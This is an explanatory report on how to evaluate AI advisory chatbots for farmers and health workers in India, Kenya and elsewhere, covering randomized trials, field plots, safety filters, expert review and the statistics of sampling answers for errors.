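A reviewer in Delhi who knows no medicine can still compare patient outcome rates, such as 2.2% and 2.0%. If a plausible but wrong dose makes enough patients ill, the rates will change even if nobody recognised the mistake. But most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in care may barely change the rates.

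The 2025 study and the trial may therefore both be right. Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the physicians' ratings implied, and one such error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. That range is consistent with the calculated benefit, but also with no benefit, in which case the better ratings would reflect only better notes. The range does exclude a large benefit, which the ratings alone could not do. Penda regularly audited its clinicians before it had the tool, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more.

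Patient outcomes can also make inappropriate prescribing look better than it is. In the 2025 study, patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they wanted. The trial counted some return visits as treatment failures, so a tool that reduced needless antibiotic prescribing could get a worse result for doing so. The trial's physicians decided whether each event really was a failure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a patient who is content with the wrong drug may never report anything for them to review.

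Two weeks is also too short to measure the benefit of some of the most valuable advice. A clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. Through the stethoscope she heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Without the alert, she would have sent him home. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, so a trial like Penda's would have recorded the visit as a success.

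## Field trials of farm advice

Researchers can also test farm advice by its results, as the Kenyan patient trial did for a clinic tool. They recruit farmers who don't yet have a service, offer it to a random half of them, and compare the two halves' harvests, so nobody has to judge the advice itself. Because chance decided who got the offer, the halves should have similar soil, money and skill. If their harvests differ by more than chance would produce, the service made the difference.

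The trial compares everyone who was offered the service, including people who ignored it, with the half who weren't offered it. It doesn't compare users alone because they are often more motivated farmers, and no one can identify which farmers in the other half would have used the service. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering the service, which is usually smaller than the effect on its users.

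### What to measure and whom to randomize

Extension trials measure some or all of farmers' knowledge, practices, yields (harvest per hectare) and earnings. Knowledge and practices are the easiest to change and to measure. But someone has to decide which quiz answers are correct and which practices are good, so an expert's mistake can distort these scores just as it can distort a reference answer.

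Yield and income can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the advice, but they vary a great deal between farms and seasons for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as rain.

Farmers also pass advice on to each other, which can make a trial understate a service's benefit. If a service raises its users' yields by 4%, and their neighbours in the comparison group learn enough from them to gain 1%, the trial will find a gain of only 3%. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, saw signs of such sharing in India, where cotton farmers outside their trial lost less of the crop to pests if they knew someone who had the service.

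Researchers often avoid the problem by giving the service to everyone they recruit in some villages and no one in others. But farmers in one village share rain, soil and pests, so ten farmers from a single village provide less information than ten from ten villages. The trial therefore has to be larger.

### Rice farmers in Odisha

The largest trial to measure yields tested Ama Krushi, a free phone service run by the Indian state of Odisha. The service calls farmers about once a week with recorded advice adapted to their location and type of land. Farmers can also phone in a question and get a recorded answer from a local agronomist within a few days. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (*The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, 2025) recruited 13,675 rice farmers in five districts that the state had left out of the early rollout, and offered the service to half of them. They randomized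 households rather than villages, so neighbours may have shared some of the advice.

The team surveyed 5,204 of the farmers after the 2021 and 2022 seasons and estimated yields for the whole sample from satellite images:

| Measure | Change with the service | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a farming quiz | +0.11 standard deviations | Yes |
| Yield, from surveys | +1.7% | No |
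| Total harvest, from surveys | +4.1% | Yes |
| Farmers losing over half their rice (2022) | −2.0 points, from 20.8% | Borderline |
| Yield, from satellites, 2021 (5,204 farmers) | +0.5% | Borderline |
| Yield, from satellites, 2022 (13,667 farmers) | −0.2% | No |

The harvest figure is the most impressive, but it is weaker evidence of good advice than it looks, because a farmer can harvest more rice by planting more land as well as by growing it better. Farmers whose yields had been low before the trial planted about 4% more land when they had the service, and Cole and colleagues calculate that this could explain about 60% of the increase in their harvest. The advice may have given them the confidence to expand, but that doesn't show that its recommendations on seed or fertiliser were right.

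Profits varied too much to show clearly whether the service raised them. The researchers collected costs and sales for only part of the sample in one season, and the estimated effect ranged from a fall of about 19% to a rise of 28%. By 2022 the service cost only 37 US cents per farmer a year, so even a small gain would justify it. Cole and colleagues put the long-run benefits at about ten times the cost, but this figure relies on the profits of farmers in areas hit by heavy rain. Two of the researchers work for Precision Development, the nonprofit that built the service, and a third sits on its board.

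#### Measuring yield from satellites

Unlike surveys, satellite images aren't affected by farmers exaggerating or declining to take part. To relate the images to yields, the team made 1,247 crop cuts, in which staff harvest and weigh the rice from a small section of a field. A machine-learning model then learned to predict these yields from plant greenness and other data. Its typical error was 1,194 kg per hectare, or 37% of the average yield. Its predictions also clustered towards the middle of the range, which probably makes any real difference between the groups look smaller.

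The 2022 results also depended on which measure of plot area the team used. Yield is harvest divided by area, and the team had two areas for each farmer's main rice plot: the one the farmer reported that year, and one that staff had measured by GPS before the trial. The same reported harvests gave a yield gain of 1.9% with the farmers' areas and a loss of 0.2% with the GPS areas, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. Cole and colleagues suspect that farmers plant different parts of a plot in different years, so the old GPS boundary no longer matched the crop. If so, the team needed local knowledge of where the rice was to use the GPS measurements correctly.

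#### The effect of the weather

Almost all of the benefit in 2021 came from areas where very heavy rain had submerged fields. Farmers there harvested 9.4% more with the service, compared with about 1% more elsewhere. In 2022, the service reduced the share of farmers with severe losses from 27.8% to about 22% in areas with too little rain. It made no difference where a river suddenly flooded, probably because no advice could have saved those crops.

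Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the team compared many subgroups. But they fit how the service works, because it tells farmers when to sow after late rain and what to do after a downpour. They also mean that a trial in a mild season could show no benefit, while the same trial a year later could show a substantial one.

### Text messages about lime

Acidic soil stunts maize. Farmers can correct the acidity cheaply with agricultural lime, but few in western Kenya or Rwanda had ever used it. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments in which three organisations sent text messages recommending lime to farmers, with more than 128,000 farmers taking part in total. In four of the experiments, the messages also recommended particular fertilisers.

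The team counted purchases, using sales records and discount coupons that farmers redeemed at local shops. The messages raised the odds of following a recommendation by 22% (95% interval 16% to 29%), or about two percentage points. The effect was small, but each text cost less than a third of a cent. Repeating a message helped a little. Mentioning local soil data made no detectable difference, and neither did a phone call from a field officer.

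The messages seemed to have a larger effect on lime use in surveys than in purchase records. Farmers buying lime elsewhere may explain part of the gap, but in one project, farmers whose answers didn't match the records were less able to name the shop and more likely to name a seller that had no lime in stock at the time. Trials of advice that rely on farmers' own accounts, as most do, may therefore overstate how many farmers follow it.

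Purchases don't show whether the advice was right. Fabregas and colleagues estimated that the benefits of a large programme would be 46 times its cost, but they had no yield data and took the value of lime and fertiliser from agronomists' experiments. If lime had been useless on these farms, the messages would have persuaded just as many people to buy it, so the trial's main result would have been the same.

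### Answers to individual farmers in Gujarat

The older service Avaaj Otalo, on which the Odisha team based Ama Krushi, is the closest to a chatbot. Cotton farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat could phone in a question and get a recorded reply from an agronomist, and they also received a weekly message. Cole and Fernando gave 400 households the service, another 400 the service plus a yearly training session, and 400 neither. Over two years, nearly 90% of those with access called the line and 40% asked a question.

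Farmers with the service relied less on pesticide dealers, who earn commission on what they sell, and reported using more of the recommended inputs for cotton. The second result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The study found no systematic gain in yields or profits.

An earlier draft, *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2016), was much more positive. It reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin, and by 8.6% for cotton among farmers who got reminders. Neither gain is among the main findings of the published article. With several crops and groups and very noisy yields, some comparison is likely to look good by chance. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a striking result for one crop unless the researchers had named that crop in advance.

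Cole and Fernando also couldn't say beforehand which practices ought to change, because each farmer got different advice. This difficulty applies even more to chatbots. If one farmer rightly learned to spray less pesticide and another rightly learned to spray more, the average amount could stay the same. Cole and Fernando combined many practices into an index, but somebody still had to decide what counted as an improvement. Yield doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to measure it even though the data are noisy.

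### Digital Green's videos

Before FarmerChat, Digital Green made instructional videos featuring local farmers. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, summarises a trial of these videos in *An Evaluation of Digital Green's Agricultural Extension Program in India*. The trial involved women rice farmers in 420 villages in Bihar. All the villages got in-person training in a method of growing rice with less water, and most also got videos about it. The trial therefore tested whether adding videos improves training, not whether the advice was good.

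The videos didn't increase the number of women who used the method, at least as the survey measured it. A conventional analysis found no clear gain in yields or profits either. A second analysis, designed to limit the effect of a few very large harvests, found yields 12% to 18% higher for two of the four versions of the video. The researchers suggest that women may have adopted some steps of the method, which the survey didn't count. That is possible, but the higher yields would be more convincing if the survey had also found a change in practice.

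The headline figure also changed between two versions of a study by Baul, Karlan and colleagues. *Improving Smallholder Agriculture via Video-Based Group Extension* (2020) reported gains of 20% to 30%. In a revised draft (2024), they described the average effects as large but imprecise, and gave more weight to a gain of 15% to 18% for the median farm. They also cite a trial in Uganda in which Digital Green's approach raised yields by about 10% compared with no training.

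*Supporting Digital Green*, by the research and advisory organisation IDinsight, describes a trial of a later phone service with more than 2,000 cashew farmers in 81 communities. The share of farmers who reported using new practices rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. IDinsight also reviewed the earlier studies of Digital Green and judged the evidence generally positive on knowledge and adoption but mixed on yields.

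### How many farmers a trial needs

A review that Cole and colleagues cite found an average yield gain of 4% across seven digital farm programmes. A trial of a chatbot should probably be able to detect a gain of that size. When the outcome is an average rather than a failure rate, the usual formula is:

- farmers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

The standard deviation measures how much yields vary between farms. If it is 50% of the average yield:

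- 2 × 7.84 × (50 ÷ 4)² = 2,450 farmers per group

In Odisha, the standard deviation before the trial was about 60% of the average, which would raise the number to about 3,500. Adjusting for each farm's earlier yields could lower that number.

Randomizing whole villages requires more farmers. The correction depends on how alike yields are within a village. Suppose the team recruits ten farmers in each, and the correlation between two farmers in the same village is 0.1:

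- 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9
- 2,450 × 1.9 ≈ 4,650 farmers per group

That is 9,300 farmers in about 930 villages. Recruiting five farmers per village would reduce the total to about 6,900 but require nearly 1,400 villages, and travel between villages is often the main expense.

These numbers help explain the mixed results of the earlier trials. By the same formula, Cole and Fernando's trial could reliably detect only a gain of about 9% or more, even without any allowance for villages. They say the trial was probably too small to measure effects on yield, so their result isn't evidence that phone advice doesn't work.

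### What an average gain can hide

Agronomists can check fixed messages before anyone hears them. Ama Krushi made about 50 calls to each farmer in a season, so its staff had a manageable number of scripts to check. Only 4% of farmers asked the hotline a question in the first season, so the trial mostly tested vetted advice. FarmerChat writes a new answer to each question, and the farmer gets it before an agronomist could check it.

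The earlier trials show that farmers will act on advice from a phone, and they probably wouldn't ignore a chatbot. Its advice might be more useful, since it answers the farmer's own question within seconds. But the trials tested vetted scripts, so their good results provide little evidence about the accuracy of a chatbot's unvetted answers.

A trial of the chatbot itself would include the effects of its mistakes, but only as part of an average. Suppose 1,000 farmers use one. Good advice raises the yields of 950 of them by 6%, and a wrong herbicide or dose costs the other 50 a third of their crop:

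- (950 × 6% − 50 × 34%) ÷ 1,000 = 4%

The researchers would report a gain of 4%, the same as for a service that harmed nobody. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports one such case, in which a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, lost nearly 25 acres of sesame seedlings in 2026 after following a chatbot's advice on weeds and pests.

Counting severe losses separately, as the Odisha team did, helps detect harm if the harm is common enough. In Odisha, 20.8% of farmers without the service lost more than half their rice in 2022. If bad advice ruined the crops of one farmer in 100, that share would rise to about 21.6%, because some of those crops would have failed anyway. Detecting the increase would take about 42,000 farmers per group, before adjusting for clustering by village. Good advice could also hide the increase. The Odisha service reduced severe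 losses by two percentage points, which would outweigh it.

A trial also doesn't show which answers were bad. If yields don't improve, the cause might be wrong advice, or right advice that farmers couldn't afford to follow. To find out, the operator would still need someone with local knowledge to read the conversations.

### The chatbot trials under way

Several trials of AI advice are in progress, but none appears to have published results yet. Their plans are public because economists usually register trials in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

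The main test of FarmerChat is in Nakuru County, Kenya. Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, plan to study 3,000 farmers in 600 villages over two seasons, ending in March 2027. In half of the villages, staff help farmers install the app and advise them on how to ask questions. Farmers in half of the villages with this help, and half of those without it, see a short video featuring a local farmer, meant to raise their aspirations. This gives four groups of 150 villages, and the researchers can use all 600 villages to test the app and also to test the video.

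The main outcomes are farmers' knowledge, farming practices, use of advice and ability to make decisions. Productivity and income are secondary, which makes sense given the size of the trial. With five farmers per village and the same assumptions as before, the smallest average yield gain it could detect is about 6%. That average includes everyone who got help with the app, so if only half of them used it, the users' yields would need to rise by about 12%.

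The results will also be harder to interpret because FarmerChat is free, so farmers in the comparison villages can install it themselves, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The service is also changing during the trial, as Digital Green released a new version of the app in 2026. An amendment published in the AEA RCT Registry in April 2026 adds activities in 200 of the 300 FarmerChat villages. In 100 of these, Digital Green will introduce the app to more people, and in the other 100, users will meet to share experiences and give feedback. A comparison of all 300 villages with the rest will include any effects of these activities.

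A second FarmerChat trial covers 317 kebeles, Ethiopia's smallest administrative units, in the Oromia region. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), the trial will follow about 2,600 farmers until January 2028. In one group of kebeles, extension agents learn to use the app. In another, they also encourage farmers to use it, and in a third, they do neither. In the first group, an agent who knows the area may notice a wrong answer before it reaches a farmer.

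The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect a change in farm revenue only if it is at least about 21% of the average. Even a very good chatbot is unlikely to raise revenue that much, so the trial may well find no significant change whether or not the advice works. It has a better chance of detecting changes in farming practices, though perhaps not as good as the registry figures imply. The registry lists the smallest detectable increase in the share of farmers using chemical fertiliser as 3.5 percentage points, from 45%, but also as 0.17 standard deviations, which would be more than 8 points for a yes-or-no measure.

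*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. All four groups get a chatbot that recommends fertiliser and gives a single figure for the expected return. In three of the groups, it also explains how much the return could vary with weather and prices. The trial will measure yields, but it can't show whether farmers are better off with the chatbot than without it. If the chatbot gave everyone the same wrong fertiliser rate, all four groups would suffer equally, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

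Another trial in Kenya is still at the pilot stage. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a WhatsApp chatbot that advises farmers and the local agents who sell them supplies, and helps the two groups coordinate. The pilot runs until January 2027, and a larger trial will follow. One group in the larger trial will get only the advice, so the researchers can separate its effect from that of the coordination.

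### Testing the advice on the plot

A field experiment can test advice directly. To find out which fertilisers a soil needs, agronomists divide part of a farm into small plots. One plot gets nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and each of the others goes without one of them. If the plot without potassium yields as much as the full one, the farmer doesn't need to buy potassium. Repeating this on many farms creates local ground truth, which experts can use to write reference answers. Demonstration plots are usually simpler. They show the recommended method next to the usual one, mainly to persuade visiting farmers.

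Rice Crop Manager, a web tool developed for Odisha in 2015, recommends the type, amount and timing of fertiliser for an individual field. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo, writing for the International Rice Research Institute, report yields 17% to 19% higher in fields where farmers followed its advice than under their usual practice. This gain is roughly ten times the 1.7% that Cole and colleagues found, also for rice in Odisha.

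The two services gave different advice, and farmers who follow a tool's recommendations may already be better farmers. Both figures could also be right, because one covers farmers who followed the advice and the other covers everyone who was offered it. If following the advice raises yields by 18%, and the offer leads one farmer in ten to follow it, the average gain across everyone offered it is 1.8%. In a review of 41 randomized evaluations, J-PAL warns that results from test plots don't reliably carry over to real farms.

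Field experiments can also show that experts are wrong. Agronomists commonly treat soil with a pH below 5.5 as too acidic for maize. Fabregas and colleagues examined more than 9,000 soil tests from their study areas. Where the messages recommended lime, 68% of the tests fell below that threshold. A reviewer applying the rule would conclude that about a third of farmers there had received the wrong advice. But on test plots run by One Acre Fund, one of the organisations that sent the messages, lime's effect on yields did not differ significantly above and below the threshold. Soil tests are also imprecise. When one laboratory unknowingly tested the same samples twice, the correlation between the results was only 0.7.

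Nobody seems to have tested a farm chatbot's recommendations in this way, although it would be fairly simple. On each farm, staff could split a field in two and toss a coin to decide which half gets the chatbot's fertiliser recommendation. The other half would get the extension service's. Both halves have the same farmer, rain and, more or less, soil, so most of the variation that makes large trials necessary disappears. The formula becomes:

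- farms = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the difference between halves ÷ gap)²

If the difference in yield between two halves of a field typically varies by 20% of the average yield, detecting a 4% gap would take 7.84 × (20 ÷ 4)² = 196 farms, and detecting a 10% gap would take 32. The 20% is a guess, but if it were twice as large, the smaller gap would still take only 784 farms, far fewer than the 9,300 farmers in the village trial. The test would show whether the recommendation was right for those fields, but not whether farmers would follow it.

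A farmer can also run a small trial herself. Two of the text-message programmes advised people to try lime on a small part of their land first, which limits their losses if the advice is wrong. One strip is weak evidence, since it may be in the wettest corner of the field, but she will notice if the crop there dies. A chatbot could make the same suggestion whenever it recommends an unfamiliar product.

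Plots work well for testing advice on fertiliser and seed varieties, because the farmer can grow two options side by side. Other advice is harder to test this way. A farmer can test an armyworm treatment only when there are armyworms, and the insects may move from the untreated half of the plot to the treated half. The results of advice on when to plant depend on that year's rain, so it may take several seasons to learn whether the bean grower in Embu should have waited.

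## Checking answers after launch

A trial takes months or years, and a chatbot already in use keeps answering questions during that time. Bharat-VISTAAR received 7.2 million queries in about five months, or about 48,000 a day. If an expert can check 100 answers a day, the service would need 480 experts to check them all. Operators therefore use software to block errors that fixed rules can detect, send some questions to people, and check a sample of the remaining answers.

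### From question to answer

*KrishokTech*, a system for Bengali-speaking farmers, runs several checks on a question before giving advice. It first compares the question with a list of high-risk topics. A farmer who asks which pesticide to use on leaves with yellow spots would pass this check. If he asks how to apply paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, the software stops there and gives him the number of a farm helpline.

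Yellow spots aren't on the list, so the software looks for a crop name, finds none and prompts him for one. He chooses potato, and the software leaves out passages that are only about other crops. A language model then drafts an answer, and a final check compares every dose in it with the retrieved passage and with official ranges. In a demonstration with a potato question, the draft contained a dose ten times too high. The software deleted the sentence with that dose and sent the rest.

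Each check works well on its own narrow task. Of 200 questions from farmers, 30 named no crop, and *KrishokTech* stopped all 30 and let the other 170 through. The dose check removed 114 of 118 errors that the researchers had planted and rejected none of 38 correct answers. But when the list of high-risk topics covered only formal English and Bengali, it caught 1 of 85 dangerous requests in informal spellings such as "parakwat". After the team added a step to standardise spellings, it caught all 85. The researchers wrote those requests themselves, and farmers will probably use spellings that they didn't think of.

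The dose check also can't show whether the spots are blight. A farmer who gets a product name without a dose may guess the dose. The team hasn't measured any effect on farmers' decisions or crops.

A developer could instead train the model to avoid dangerous advice, but this is less reliable. In the same team's tests for *KrishokChat*, every system invented some chemical advice, and a model fine-tuned on farm data lost its tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Singh and colleagues keep answers that recommend banned pesticides out of FarmerChat's training data, but the model could still name one. A filter on every outgoing answer can block any pesticide name on its list, but somebody has to keep the list current for each country.

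### Danger signs in health questions

Noora Health, a nonprofit, trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, and supports them on WhatsApp after they go home. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, and software helps them find the emergencies. At first, a language model used a list of danger signs to classify messages as emergencies or not. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which the model only translates the message and picks out the symptoms and context, such as the stage of pregnancy. Fixed rules written by clinicians then determine whether the message is an emergency. Burning urination during pregnancy, for example, counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

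Two clinicians labelled 427 test messages, and the senior clinician's label was used where they disagreed. The old system caught 57% of the 147 emergencies. The new one caught 81% and missed about 28. The rules account for most of the gain, since a language model that was given the same rules and made the decision itself caught 84%.

Separating the steps mainly helps staff see what went wrong. The system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and clinicians could fix that by widening the rule. It also raised a false alarm over a question about an unborn baby's lungs because the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother, which was a problem for the engineers. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026.

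The system has since processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses called 17.8% of those flags unnecessary and haven't reported more missed emergencies than before. This is only weak reassurance, because nurses work under time pressure and Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' labels as noisy.

A chatbot that replies directly to patients needs to send a safe reply as well as warn staff. MATRI, an Indian maternal health assistant, sends a text written by experts when it detects an emergency. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system missed 31 (11.5%) of 270 test cases that needed urgent or same-day care. A second check, run after the model had drafted its answer, produced 160 of the system's 263 warnings, so checking the question alone would have missed many more cases. In early tests the emergency texts existed only in English, so a woman writing in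 Hindi or Assamese could have received one she couldn't read. The team planned to add local-language versions for the launch.

Many messages don't contain enough information to apply any rule. The instructions for the triage model in *Script Gap* include a third verdict, "insufficient information", but tell the model to choose "emergency" when in doubt between the two. For the child with a cough, the chatbot should ask how many breaths he takes in a minute, and send him to a clinic if nobody can count them. Noora's software can't ask such questions, so the nurses do.

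### Questions the chatbot can't answer

ASHABot, the assistant for community health workers in Rajasthan, searches documents curated by doctors for an answer. If it finds none, it replies that it has no answer and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers and have 18 months of training. Software combines their replies and uses the majority answer. If there is a tie, or fewer than three useful replies, it sends the question to more nurse-midwives.

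*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a 107-day test in which a chatbot forwarded 264 questions from 20 health workers to 15 nurse-midwives. Only 19 of the questions got an agreed answer. The chatbot sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about 26 per question, and they ignored most of them. An individual reply took 31 hours on average, and an agreed answer took 59 hours. By then the health workers had usually found the answer elsewhere.

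The nurse-midwives had good reasons not to reply. They weren't paid for the work. Some questions were too vague, such as one about a dose where it was unclear whether the patient was the mother or the baby, and there was no way to ask for the missing detail. Some nurse-midwives also feared being blamed for a wrong answer, or being embarrassed if they admitted on record that they didn't know.

A more serious gap in this design is that nurse-midwives never see answers that are wrong but confident. Before the launch, two doctors gave ASHABot's answers average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, so some errors were likely to get through. Project staff watched the conversations during the study, but a larger service couldn't do that for every answer.

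Supervisors can also be wrong. One health worker believed that patients should take iron tablets at night after food, while ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, but according to Ramjee and colleagues, the chatbot was correct.

### Checking every answer

CataractBot, which answers questions about cataract surgery at an eye hospital in Bangalore, sends every medical answer to a doctor. The patient gets the answer within about ten seconds, marked as unverified. The doctor then says whether it is accurate and complete, and if it isn't, writes a correction, which the chatbot uses to write a new answer. If the doctor doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. Patient coordinators do the same for questions about appointments and insurance.

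*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee et al., 2024), a 24-week study, found that a check took 160 minutes on average. The doctors approved 85% of the medical answers and left only about 1% unchecked. The coordinators left a quarter of theirs unchecked, mostly during the rush of questions on the day before surgery.

That record is far better than ASHABot's, but the five doctors and two coordinators shared only about 1,800 answers, or 11 a day between them. A 160-minute delay also matters little to a patient asking when he can wash his hair, but one who has just lost his sight in the treated eye needs an answer sooner. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of the same chatbot, reports that users trusted it because experts verified the answers. An operator that promises verification and then skips it may therefore lead users to trust the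 chatbot more than they should.

Pezego, a pest advice service in Ghana, has an extension officer from the farmer's area check each new draft before the farmer sees it. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135 drafts from training sessions. Officers changed the substance of 19, and 16 of those changes concerned the choice or dose of a pesticide. For instance, they added the names of brands sold locally or the amount to put in a knapsack sprayer. A reviewer abroad could not easily have supplied these details.

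The officers may have let some errors through. They changed 14% of drafts, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that they noticed mistakes, or conflicts with local pesticide guidelines, in nearly half of cases. They are also busy, with an average of 1,481 farmers each.

To save officers' time, Pezego stores approved answers and reuses them, without a new check, for similar reports about the same crop, pest and growth stage. In a simulation with 1,240 reports, it reused answers for 60% of them. If an officer approves a bad answer, reuse sends it to every farmer who reports a similar problem. A second officer should probably check an answer before the service reuses it.

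An AI judge could help officers decide which drafts to read first. Li and colleagues report that theirs caught 16 of the 19 drafts that needed changes and wrongly flagged 2 others. Those counts imply an accuracy of 96%, but the paper gives 92%, so one of the figures must be wrong.

### Correcting the source

Correcting an answer helps one user, but the same error will return unless its source is corrected. When field workers tried out ASHABot before launch, they found 9 inaccurate answers among 374. Three came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. The team added answers verified by doctors and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent additions. A health worker who checks the original document will still find the wrong dose until the government corrects it too.

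At the eye hospital, a senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to CataractBot's document collection. Experts approved 66% of answers in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four. Better documents probably explain much of the increase, although the experts may also have become less strict.

Doctors' corrections can conflict. One doctor approved advice to wait 10 days after surgery before washing one's hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the collection. The chatbot then told some patients 10 days, some two weeks and some 10 to 14 days, and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a separate section for each doctor. A farm service could keep a separate section for each district, but only where the correct advice differs between places. If two agronomists give different doses for the same field, someone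 has to find out which is right.

### Choosing which answers to check

In 2024, Digital Green was manually reviewing 15% of its usage logs (Loukides, *Generative AI for Farming*, 2024). FarmerChat has since given more than 8 million answers, and 15% of those would be 1.2 million. But the precision of an estimate depends on how many answers experts check and hardly at all on their share of the total. A random sample of 1,000 is about as informative for 8 million answers as for 100,000.

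A random sample contains few of the answers that worry operators most, though. If one question in 2,000 is about a newly arrived pest, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. Operators should therefore check extra answers about high-risk topics, new pests and rare crops, and extra answers in languages that the chatbot handles badly.

The extra answers would distort a simple average, so the operator has to weight the results. Suppose experts check about 590 answers chosen at random from the whole service. They then add 270 random answers about pesticide doses and 140 in a weak language:

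| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide doses | 5% | 300 | 36 | 12% | 0.60% |
| Other answers in the weak language | 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 1.50% |
| Everything else | 85% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 2.55% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 81 | | 4.65% |

The weighted error rate is 4.65%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing 81 by 1,000 gives 8.1%, which is far too high because the experts deliberately checked more answers where errors were common. Checking this way barely reduced overall precision, since a purely random sample of 1,000 would have had a margin of 1.3 points. It also cut the margin for pesticide doses from about 9 points to 4.

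Weighting works only if the operator chooses answers at random within each group. Answers that users complained about, or that an AI judge flagged, are useful for finding faults but don't represent the rest. MATRI's staff review conversations every week to find recurring problems, and Jha and colleagues rightly don't use these reviews to estimate an error rate.

### How many clean checks rule out rare harm

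Suppose experts check 300 random answers and find no serious error. If 1% of all answers contained one, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out anything lower. A simple approximation works for any large sample without errors:

- highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of clean checks

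| Clean checks | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors in 8 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 80,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800 |

One expert doing 100 checks a day would need 300 working days to complete 30,000. The checks would cost about $275,000 at the $9.17 per assessment that raters earned in the Rwandan study. Finding one serious error would raise the upper limit on the serious error rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. The operator can't assume that the result still holds after a major change to the model.

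The same limit applies to missed emergencies. Noora's software left about 124,000 messages unflagged. If clinicians checked 300 of them and found no emergency, the rest could still include more than 1,200.

All this assumes that the reviewer recognises every serious error she sees. If she doesn't, the formula becomes:

- highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ [clean checks × (1 − false approval rate)]

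If reviewers approve 75% of wrong answers, 300 checks that find no errors rule out only error rates above 4%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 120,000 such checks. If reviewers can't recognise a type of error at all, no number of checks can show how often it occurs. For example, if transcripts don't mention the child's breathing rate, reviewing a million of them can't show how many of the children had pneumonia.

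Concentrating on risky topics can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If only pesticide doses could cause serious harm, and they made up 5% of answers, the operator would need to show only that fewer than 1 in 500 of those answers were seriously wrong. That takes 1,500 checks that find no serious errors, instead of 30,000. However, this assumes that the other 95% are harmless, which may be wrong. For example, an operator might well have filed a question about a child's cough under minor illnesses, even though a cough can be a symptom of something serious.

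### Asking users what happened

How soon an operator asks users what happened after the advice should depend on the problem. A farmer can say within days whether the armyworms died, but a mother with a sick child needs a message within hours asking whether the child is breathing faster or has stopped drinking. Her reply may also get the child to a clinic in time, which is more important than collecting data.

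One report proves little about the advice, since most fevers pass without treatment and rain can kill pests. Many similar reports are more informative. If twenty farmers in one district say the same spray failed, the pest may have become resistant or a shop may be selling a fake product. Either would be a reason to send an agronomist and review the advice.

The people who reply may not be typical. A farmer who lost her crop may have stopped using the service, and the family of a child who died may not want to answer a chatbot. Suppose advice harmed 100 of 1,000 users. Half of the unharmed users reply, but only a fifth of the harmed ones do:

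- replies from unharmed users = 900 × 50% = 450
- replies from harmed users = 100 × 20% = 20
- harm among those who reply = 20 ÷ 470 = 4.3%

The true rate is 10%. Sending the same message to more users wouldn't help, because the same kinds of people would reply. The operator could instead choose 100 of the 530 who didn't reply and make a serious effort to reach them, by phone or through a local health worker. If it reached all of them and found that 15 had come to harm, the estimate would be:

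- (470 × 4.3% + 530 × 15%) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 10%

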